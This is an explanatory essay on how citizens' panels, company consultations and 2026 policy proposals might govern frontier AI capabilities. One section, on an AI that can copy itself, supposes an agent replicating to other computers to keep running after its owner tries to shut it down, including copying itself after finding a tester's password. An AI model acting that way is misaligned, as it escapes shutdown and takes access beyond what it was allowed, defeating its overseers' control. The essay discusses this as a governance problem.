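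In March 2026 a working group that included the Colorado Technology Association agreed on a revised version of Colorado's law. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that the group still wanted companies to tell consumers clearly when they used AI for an important decision, and wanted to divide liability between developers and users according to their part in what went wrong. By July the state had narrowed the law. Whether or not legislators had looked at Stanford's poll, they did not have to respond to it, and the technology companies had a representative in the working group.

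### What companies did with the public's advice

AI companies have run their own consultations. They can act on the results without waiting for a parliament, but they also don't have to explain to a parliament why they ignored them.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has the clearest link to a product. About 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for a chatbot by voting online on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own. They did not meet or hear from experts, so this was not a citizens' panel. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained an experimental model on them.

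About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people.

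Anthropic decided which principle to take. The exercise could not have removed a capability in any case, because a constitution governs only behaviour.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for now.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the teams' methods. Participants answer open questions online and rate one another's answers. Software then looks for answers popular across different groups, and GPT-4 uses them to draft a policy. Experts and members of the public revise the draft before a final vote. The team tried the method with Americans, developing policies on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and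 wars. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting policies.

Those figures are high partly because the method is designed to find agreement. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. A ban on some use of AI is supported by 90% of one group and 40% of the other, or 65% overall. A rule requiring a warning is supported by 62% and 60%, or 61% overall. The ban would come first in an ordinary vote. A method that ranks each idea by its support in the less favourable group would put the warning first, because 60% is more than 40%. This is a sensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but like the Danish search for consensus, it would tend to filter out prohibitions that divide people.

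OpenAI set up a team to continue this work. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. It changed some of the passages they disagreed with and left others alone, so the participants influenced the rules, but OpenAI decided how much.

Meta has used deliberative polls, which give people more chance to learn than an online vote does. Its 2023 Community Forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The 393 Americans discussed topics including how human-like chatbots should be and how flexibly they should respond. *DeliberationBench* (2026) lists these topics and reuses the forum's data to study how AI models influence people's opinions. Stanford both ran and analysed the poll, and Fishkin contributed to the official results, *Meta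 Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

Meta reported that most participants in each country would accept human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. It is hard to trace what two years of public forums changed in Meta's products. A leaked document had a more obvious influence on the company's rules. In August 2025 Reuters used it to reveal that those rules had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta then removed the passages.

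In November 2025 Stanford held a similar forum on AI agents, involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It had 503 participants in the United States and India. Several outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, which makes the forum more credible than a consultation that one company runs alone.

Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than assume them. The announcement gives no percentages from before and after the discussions, so it doesn't show how much opinion changed or how many people remained opposed.

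Requiring approval is a modest version of what the Swiss assembly asked for, since it keeps the final decision with a person. A company can also add an approval step to a product without giving up the capability. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, and that the company was already focusing on these areas. The companies were already selling agents by then, and had not promised to stop if the public objected.

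## Can a citizens' panel judge a frontier AI capability?

No citizens' panel has yet had to decide whether a frontier AI capability should exist. A panel that tried would have to understand technical tests and finish before newer models made its decision outdated. Some of the evidence might be too dangerous to publish, and people outside the panel would have chosen most of the rest.

### What members learn

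In November 2025 Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI glasses with 319 Americans. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave the participants a multiple-choice quiz before and after.

| Subject of the question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What it means for a language model to "hallucinate" | 38% | 55% |
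| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

The participants learned what the terms meant but not much about how the systems work. The last score is so low that they might have done better by guessing, so the question may have had several right answers or one very tempting wrong answer. Many participants were also new to AI, since 58% spent no time on a typical day using it for work or school.

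The participants' opinions firmed up more than their knowledge grew. Before the discussions, 55% opposed letting AI glasses decide for themselves what to record, and 13% gave no opinion. Afterwards, 73% were opposed and 4% gave no opinion. Many worried about recording people who had not agreed to it, a problem people can understand without knowing how a model learns. A panel on AI hacking tools would need more technical knowledge, because the danger depends on how well the tools work.

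*Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy*, a study of a Polish assembly on energy poverty, found that members felt better informed afterwards. This is weaker evidence of learning than quiz scores would be, because a misleading briefing can also make people feel informed.

Lay people seem able to question experts. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody et al., 2020) studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in total. Each jury heard five witnesses, who spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions in sessions of about 20 minutes. The jurors mostly asked questions to learn facts and clear up confusion, and they tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. Several witnesses found the experience more demanding than they had expected.

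The witnesses still had a low opinion of the jurors, and one thought they had learned nothing. Roberts and colleagues point to evidence that the jurors learned a great deal, and note that some talks were too complicated. But wind farms are easier to picture than software exploits, and one of the juries met in a town near an existing wind farm.

### Reading a capability test

Panel members would not test an AI model themselves, so they would need to understand what other people's tests had established. A model's failure on a test establishes less than its success would. If a model fails a simulated attack in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Attackers can also try more often than testers do.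 A method with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts.

Members would also have to ask what the new model adds. If criminals could do the same damage with an older model, forbidding the new one would prevent little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says no common standards exist for measuring how AI adds to what people can do, so two honest testers could give a panel different answers. Members should also find out whether the testers switched off the model's filters, since a thief who copied the model could do the same.

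A patient person with a good teacher could probably learn all this in a day or two. The bigger risk is that panel members won't think to ask. In *EJAI* (2026), people judged data centre proposals using maps, documents, testimony and an AI assistant. Some participants checked the AI's claims against its sources but were less critical of the figures on the maps. Panel members might accept a chart of test scores just as readily. Roberts and colleagues recommend a session on how to interpret evidence before members hear any. The Scottish juries did not have one.

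### Slower than the models

Citizens' assemblies run for an average of 47 weeks from first meeting to last, according to Česnulaitytė. In the same OECD study, Chwalisz found that about half of the panels with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before the first meeting.

Suppose a government had ordered a panel on AI hacking on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and had then spent 12 weeks preparing it. The table uses the average length of each format.

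| Format | First to last meeting | Would have finished |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | One weekend | Early July 2026 |
| Consensus conference | 2 weeks | Mid-July 2026 |
| Citizens' jury | 5 weeks | Early August 2026 |
| Citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | Late May 2027 |

By the time any of these panels first met, Anthropic would have publicly released and then withdrawn a model of the same class, and would have been about to bring it back. It then released Opus 5 in July.

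Organisers can run a panel quickly. South Korea's panel on the two reactors reached its verdict about four months after the president's announcement. But *What does the standard say?*, guidance from the British public participation charity Involve, asks for at least 30 hours of meetings, with time between them to reflect. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that an in-person global assembly would take years and that only a mainly online consultation would be fast enough. An online consultation can be quick because it skips most of the study that gives a panel a better claim to decide than a poll.

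A panel would gain more from starting earlier than from working faster. It doesn't have to judge every model. The question of whether anyone should build AI that can shut down a power grid was the same in July as in April, even though the models had changed. A panel could answer it before any model had the skill, and testers could then check each new model against the answer. The members would have less evidence to go on, which is a problem for anyone who regulates AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes an international scientific review that calls this the "evidence dilemma." Acting early means relying on thin evidence, but waiting may leave society unprepared.

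A government could also keep a standing panel. Toronto had one for city planning from 2015 to 2017. Its 28 members trained for four days and then met for 11 full days over two years, Česnulaitytė reports. Members who already understood AI testing could consider a new result in a weekend. But companies would have two years to lobby them.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

The best proof that a model is dangerous may be an exploit for an unpatched flaw, or working instructions for making a virus. Publishing it would cause the harm the panel was trying to prevent, and showing it to a panel of 100 strangers might too.

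A government could give panel members security clearance, but vetting can take months. It also looks at debts, drug use and foreign ties, so it would exclude some groups much more than others and make the panel less like the public. American courts let jurors see classified evidence without clearance, and the judge tells them not to reveal it. That risk is reasonable with a few documents in a spy trial, but it would be reckless with instructions for a weapon, because one careless member could make them public.

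Summaries are more promising. Under a 1980 American law, prosecutors can replace a classified document with a summary if the judge finds that the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. The equivalent test for a panel would be whether members could reach the same judgement from the summary as from the full evidence. For a hacking tool they usually could, because they would need to know how often it works, what kinds of system it can break into and how long repairs would take, but would not need to see the code.

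Somebody still has to decide what the summary leaves out, and a company or ministry that cares about the result will be tempted to slant it. Britain partly addresses a similar problem in some national security cases by having a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. But after seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person.

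A panel whose members cannot see the secret evidence could use two intermediaries who can, one inclined to forbid the capability and one inclined to allow it. Both would read all the evidence and tell the members whether the summary they were given was fair. If both said it was, the members would have good grounds to trust it. If they disagreed, the members would at least know that the secret evidence was in dispute. Finding these intermediaries would be hard because the people who can test frontier models come from a small circle.

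Secrecy also strengthens Lafont's objection about blind deference, because citizens outside the panel could not read all the reasons for its decision. The organisers could publish a software exploit once most people have installed the fix, and everyone could then check the panel's reasoning. But instructions for making a biological virus would have to stay secret indefinitely.

### Who chooses the briefing?

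Roberts and colleagues cite research suggesting that nothing influences members' opinions more than the information they receive. They rank the ways of choosing witnesses from worst, letting the sponsor recommend them, to best, letting the members find their own. In every project they reviewed, however, the organisers or their advisers chose at least the opening witnesses or drew up the list. Witnesses are also hard to recruit. The organisers of the Scottish juries approached 25 people to find seven, one of whom sat on the board overseeing the project. Even the witness presented as neutral seemed biased to jurors and other witnesses.

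Involve's *Generative learning* asks organisers to let members write their own questions and choose at least some of the evidence or witnesses. But members new to a subject may not know whom to ask, and may pick people who already agree with them. South Australia combined suggestions from stakeholders and jurors in 2016, when it asked a jury of about 350 people about storing other countries' nuclear waste. Stakeholders proposed 160 possible witnesses, and the jurors added 40 and chose from the combined list. About two thirds of the jurors then rejected the plan under any circumstances, although an official inquiry had recommended pursuing it. The extra witnesses may not have changed the result, but the state clearly didn't control it.

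The wording of the question can also steer a panel, as Levidow complained of the events on biotechnology.

### An evening at Harvard

A talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026 gives some idea of how much one speaker can change the views of people new to a subject. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

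Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on an anonymous survey that 89 of about 180 attendees answered both before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and 54 of the 89 chose the same one both times.

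| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Those who knew only a little beforehand shifted the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. Many members of a citizens' panel would also start out knowing only a little. The fall among the experts is very weak evidence because it comes from two people.

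The audience changed its views without deliberating, though Soares may be right about the danger, in which case those views ended up closer to the truth. The audience heard one expert make his case and no expert argue the opposite. They did not have to defend their views to a stranger who disagreed, or spend two weeks thinking. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer beforehand was 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected, that the speaker was one-sided, and that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers.

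The evening had no control group, and nobody repeated it with a confident sceptic, who might have moved the audience the other way. Organisers of a panel could run a controlled experiment in which half the members hear the case for prohibition first and half hear it second, then check whether the order still makes a difference by the final vote.

### Letting AI brief the members

Chatbots could help members with a technical subject because they cost little and can answer as many questions as members have. The Meta forum on AI glasses had an AI moderator and a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials. Among participants, 57% used the chatbot, and 20% agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

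*DeliberationBench* tests whether chatbots change people's minds the way deliberation does. Its designers surveyed 4,088 Americans on 65 policy proposals, with each person answering on one of 12 topics. Three quarters then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. The designers compared the changes in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals.

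Talking to a model about a proposal tended to raise support for it where deliberation had also raised support. The control group showed no such pattern. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. All six models had similar effects.

Talking with the models did not bring people closer together, though. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed, whereas in the deliberative polls it had narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. The designers suspect that people are more likely to hear what they want to hear from a model than from a stranger with different politics, but they did not test this.

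The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* starts from the premise that an AI's influence on someone's views should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. This is a sensible check, but a model could pass it without being neutral. If a deliberative poll raised support for banning AI hacking tools from 50% to 55%, a model that frightened users into 80% support would have moved them in the same direction. A model could also match the polls on 64 proposals and push the opposite way on the one its maker cared about, and the overall result would barely change.

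The deliberative polls are an imperfect standard too, since somebody had to choose what went into their briefings, as the designers accept. Comparing the six models with one another would not reveal a bias they all shared. A shared bias in favour of AI companies would be especially harmful here, because the panel would be judging the products of the companies that trained its tutor.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, separate uses of AI that help members think from uses that do the thinking for them. They accept translation and captions but object to a chatbot that weighs competing arguments for members. They also approve of software that filters and ranks members' questions for the experts. That seems too generous when the subject is AI itself, because the software could drop a question that a company would rather not answer.

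Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that automatic summaries tend to lose unusual opinions, and that briefings tailored to each reader can leave people arguing from different facts. He adds that there is no established international standard for AI tools used in deliberation. Until one exists, a panel on AI would do better to give everyone the same briefing, written and checked by people, and to use AI mainly for translation.

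### Dividing the work by task

Perhaps a panel should do only the parts of the job that suit it. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the blogger Xiyue (2026) proposes that panels say what society values and how much risk it will accept. Panels would also set limits in advance on officials' emergency powers, and judge afterwards whether the officials behaved properly. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information.

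Lay people can work on quite specific value questions about technology. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) asked two citizens' juries to weigh how accurate an AI system is against how well people can explain its decisions.

Xiyue's proposal handles speed well, because the panel does its slow work before and after the emergency. It handles secrecy less well, since members could not judge an official's conduct without knowing what the official knew. There is also an older objection to dividing work this way. Christiano suggested in 2012 that citizens should set policy aims and experts should work out the means. Roberts and colleagues reply that citizens rightly care about means too, and that his arrangement would leave experts with too much discretion.

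### An AI that can copy itself

An AI agent might be able to copy itself to other computers and keep running there after its owner tries to shut it down. A hospital might want this ability in a power cut, because the software that runs its wards could move to a working machine. But if the agent moved without permission, it could be very hard to stop.

Under Xiyue's proposal, a panel would meet before anyone built the agent. Its members might decide that the hospital's gain justified the risk only if the chance of uncontrolled spread stayed below 1 in 10,000 a year. They might also let an agency shut down any suspected system for up to 14 days, provided the agency published its reasons within three days and kept life-support equipment running. If a copy later turned up on a stranger's server, engineers would find out whether the agent had moved itself there or an employee had put it there.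 A panel would then examine whether the agency had kept to its limits.

In practice the engineers would repeatedly face questions of value. Suppose the agent copied itself in 2 test runs out of 100, both times after a tester had left a password where the agent could find it. The engineers could report this accurately and still not know whether the agent "can copy itself", because that depends on how cautious a definition the panel wanted.

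The panel would also have to choose how strict a test to use. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 new agents can copy themselves. A strict test would catch 95% of those but also block 10% of the harmless agents. A lenient test would catch 80% and block 1% of the harmless agents.

| For every 1,000 agents | Dangerous ones missed | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 0.5 | 99 |
| Lenient test | 2 | 10 |

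The strict test stops 1.5 more dangerous agents, but it also stops 89 more harmless ones. Which test is better depends on how bad an uncontrolled agent would be and how useful the harmless ones are, so an engineer who makes the choice alone is deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

The panel can't avoid this by giving the engineers a maximum acceptable risk. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of a spread was below 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 years without one. They would have to rely on judgement instead, and a cautious engineer and a relaxed one could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. Panel members who set a limit without knowing what it would take to meet it may also ask for the impossible, as the group on Britain's biometrics council that wanted 100% accuracy perhaps did.

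The members and the engineers would therefore have to meet more than once. The engineers could explain what each test would miss and what it would block, the members could choose between the tests, and both groups could revisit the choice when new results came in. Every extra meeting would take time and give the engineers another chance to steer the members, so the panel would need its own technical adviser, who worked for neither the companies nor the agency.

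## How could the decision be divided among these bodies?

If a panel sets a limit and engineers test against it, someone still has to convene them, enforce the result, and hear complaints from the losing side. In 2026 several people proposed ways to divide these jobs, including the heads of two AI companies and a political theorist who favours citizens' panels.

### A worldwide consultation through chatbots

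In August 2026, Hélène Landemore published a plan in Noema for asking the whole world about AI. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had just issued a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and she noticed that it included nothing for the public to do.

Her first tier would survey people through chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, so their makers could ask hundreds of millions of people in the same week what AI should do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online and correct it. In the third, national and local citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend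 or replace the draft.

Asking the public what AI should never do lets them recommend a prohibition, an option most panels on AI have not had. But the companies would be asking about limits on their own products. Landemore turns to them because she thinks no government has the speed, will or standing to do this alone. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

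She offers some evidence that the first tier could work on a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But the interviews covered how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, and people who already use a product are probably not the most likely to want it stopped. A billion people is also only about an eighth of humanity, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

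Landemore acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A draft written by such models could reflect one narrow culture. She also accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. In the United States that correction took 132 years, from 1788 to 1920, whereas new frontier models appear every few months.

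The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. The UN adopted that declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned it into binding law took effect only in 1976. She expects anyone who refused to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That threat might work on a small country, but the United States is best placed to withhold chips, and its refusal to take part would do the most damage.

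### A witness that rivals could believe

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a narrower job for a global assembly. They argue that the stag hunt between the companies is connected to the one between Washington and Beijing, because American companies and officials use fear of China to argue against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang want each side to be able to see that the others are keeping their word, rather than a world authority that forces everyone to slow down. Evaluators inside the companies would do the checking. A citizens' assembly, representing humanity's diversity and independent of companies and governments, would act as a witness everyone could believe.

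This would meet a need, since rivals may not trust evaluators whom the companies hired. But the assembly's members could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would be vouching for what the evaluators told them. And the pledges of access that Landemore and Tang describe came from two American companies.

Choosing the members would be awkward too. If an assembly of 150 matched the world's population, about 27 members would come from India, 26 from China and 6 from the United States. Many Americans would object to having only six seats on a body that judged American companies. Organisers could hardly draw 26 Chinese citizens by lot without the Chinese government's help. The government would then know who the members were, and they might be afraid to contradict it.

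Progress toward a global assembly has also been slow. In early 2024 Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent one at a UN summit that September. In September 2026 she was still arguing for one on AI.

### Red lines from a Global AI Assembly

One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, wants the public's decisions to be binding. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes an international Global AI Assembly (GAIA). Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body would turn these red lines into standards and apply them. Xiyue suggested a similar division of work, but this one would be global and have legal force.

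National governments would handle most of the enforcement by controlling the supply of advanced chips, regulating products and attaching conditions to subsidies. One Project also wants the public to own enough of the large AI companies to influence them from the inside. It argues that GAIA could work without China, because a few democracies control the chip supply and already cooperate on export controls.

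Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is less encouraging than One Project suggests. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the agency, although One Project mentions it as a country whose agreement the agency did not always need. When the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken the rules, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block action. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

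One Project also overstates the case for citizens' panels. It says that France's climate convention produced binding recommendations, but by the two independent counts the government accepted at most a fifth of them as proposed. It also cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported panels "helping set AI rules", but people who support that may want panels only to give advice.

### How much power would the public have?

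A group led by Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation, devised a scale called Democracy Levels to compare plans like these. At level 0, a company or a government decides alone. At higher levels, public processes inform its decisions, and then make some of them. At level 5, public processes control all decisions on the subject, including when to hold a new process and how to run it.

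The consultations that Meta and OpenAI have held would sit near the bottom of this scale because the companies kept the final say. Landemore's first tier would also start there. GAIA would sit near the top, at least on paper. The scale makes it harder for a company to call a survey "democratic" without further explanation. But it measures who holds power over a decision, not how many developers the decision applies to. A company could give a citizens' panel complete control of its own models without changing what its rivals do.

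A body that decides at a high level can also have a narrow choice. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a council of 100 people, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included the companies' own, but would not draft any. The briefing is longer than any panel on AI has had, although experts from government and industry would write the material. Constitutions govern only behaviour, so the council could not forbid a capability.

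An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, but Irish citizens' assemblies have met only after both houses of parliament passed a resolution.

An assembly's answer on AI would be harder to carry out than the one on abortion, because the European Union's AI Act generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems. Irish ministers could only argue for the assembly's recommendations in Brussels. Ireland's best chance to set the agenda there is its presidency of the Council of the EU, which ends on December 31, 2026.

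### Amodei's outline of a law

On November 30, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan that relies on officials and companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies. He wants to slow AI development but still thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

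Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government would be able to block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" so that these decisions are not arbitrary or secretive. He was presumably thinking of June, when the government forced two of his company's models off the market.

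The newest idea is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows the rough effect, assuming each model takes either 120 or 30 days to build and its builders need the previous model's help from the first day.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
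|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 models a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 models a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The limit would matter most if AI made development much faster, because outsiders would then most need time to catch up. It would slow companies by less than the full length of the wait, since they could keep working with older models in the meantime. It also applies to every capability, so it would delay better translation as much as better hacking.

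Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

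None of this would amount to a prohibition. Parekh describes thresholds that would hold a model back if its safety had not improved along with its capabilities, so a company with better safeguards could go ahead. The plan also gives the public no role beyond electing the legislators. Austin argued in October that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A published administrative process would help with transparency and accountability, but how representative the system was would depend on Congress.

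### A limit without a number

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve people's freedom and control over the future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

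They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly how many options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4, so a lower score means better prediction.

A single score is convenient for an agreement between rivals, but it doesn't show which capabilities a model has. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally good at finding software flaws but differed greatly in their ability to exploit them. A limit on a single score such as perplexity might stop both models or neither.

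*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people, without naming a body to decide on its behalf.

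In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that changes can still be a limit. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had partly answered this criticism in September by calling for linked national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. However, no such agreement exists yet.

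### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused the companies of wanting a cartel, called Amodei's November plan an example, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies simply wanted to protect their position and keep out competitors.

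Some people who support regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

The accusation has some merit because the cost of obeying rules takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose tests, audits and resident evaluators cost each company $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 10% for a newcomer with $500 million. Amodei's rules would spare most start-ups because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Congress could remove much of the larger companies' advantage by charging in proportion to revenue.

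Sacks also offered an alternative in September, when he told CBS News that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports approvingly that he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay in November shows that he was partly right, because the company slowed down without a law. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

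Amodei replies that a single company that refuses to hold back can put the public at risk, however careful the others are. OpenAI makes a similar point from experience, saying that it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The companies could share that burden by agreeing to slow down together, but The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) rejects the idea that they need an exemption from antitrust law and calls the result a cartel. If companies may neither agree among themselves nor ask for a law, each can only slow down alone and hope the others follow, and the stag hunt suggests that few will keep this up for long.

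The better response to regulatory capture is to look at who writes the thresholds and who checks them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there has to be AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Amodei's plan leaves room for that, since government agencies could do the testing themselves, though they would first have to find the staff.

### Where the jobs fall

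| Plan | Who starts it | Who judges the evidence | Who decides | Who enforces | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | AI companies, then governments and the UN | Participants, with help from AI models | A global assembly | Nobody directly | Later tiers can change earlier drafts |
| One Project's GAIA | A new international body | Its technical staff | Citizens' assemblies | Mostly national governments | Nobody named |
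| Amodei's law | Each company, by assessing its model | Official or licensed testers, resident evaluators | The government | The government | Probably the company |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI companies | Nobody named | AI companies, by agreement | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### One warning, two systems

Suppose that in 2028 a Californian company is halfway through training a model when a routine test suggests the model can design viruses that existing vaccines would not stop. Amodei's law and GAIA are useful to compare here because both are at least meant to bind the company.

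If Amodei's law were in force, the company would have assessed the risks before training began, and the resident evaluators might see the result the same day. Official testers might confirm it in three weeks. The government could then stop the training and forbid the company from using the half-finished model, even internally. The whole process might take a month.

The company could challenge the order in court and would probably get a hearing. Other people would find it much harder to appeal. If officials let the training continue, a nurse in Lagos who feared a pandemic should have a say under the all-affected principle, but she would have almost no chance in an American court. Federal judges hear cases only from people with a concrete injury of their own, and a small risk shared with eight billion others seldom counts as one.

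This system could stall at the outset because Congress would have to pass the law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Cohen, quoted by Stanton, predicts that the Trump administration will veto any regulation of AI, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them in the midterms. Even a willing Congress would have to decide whom to trust with the power to block. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the government's testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the disputed order in June.

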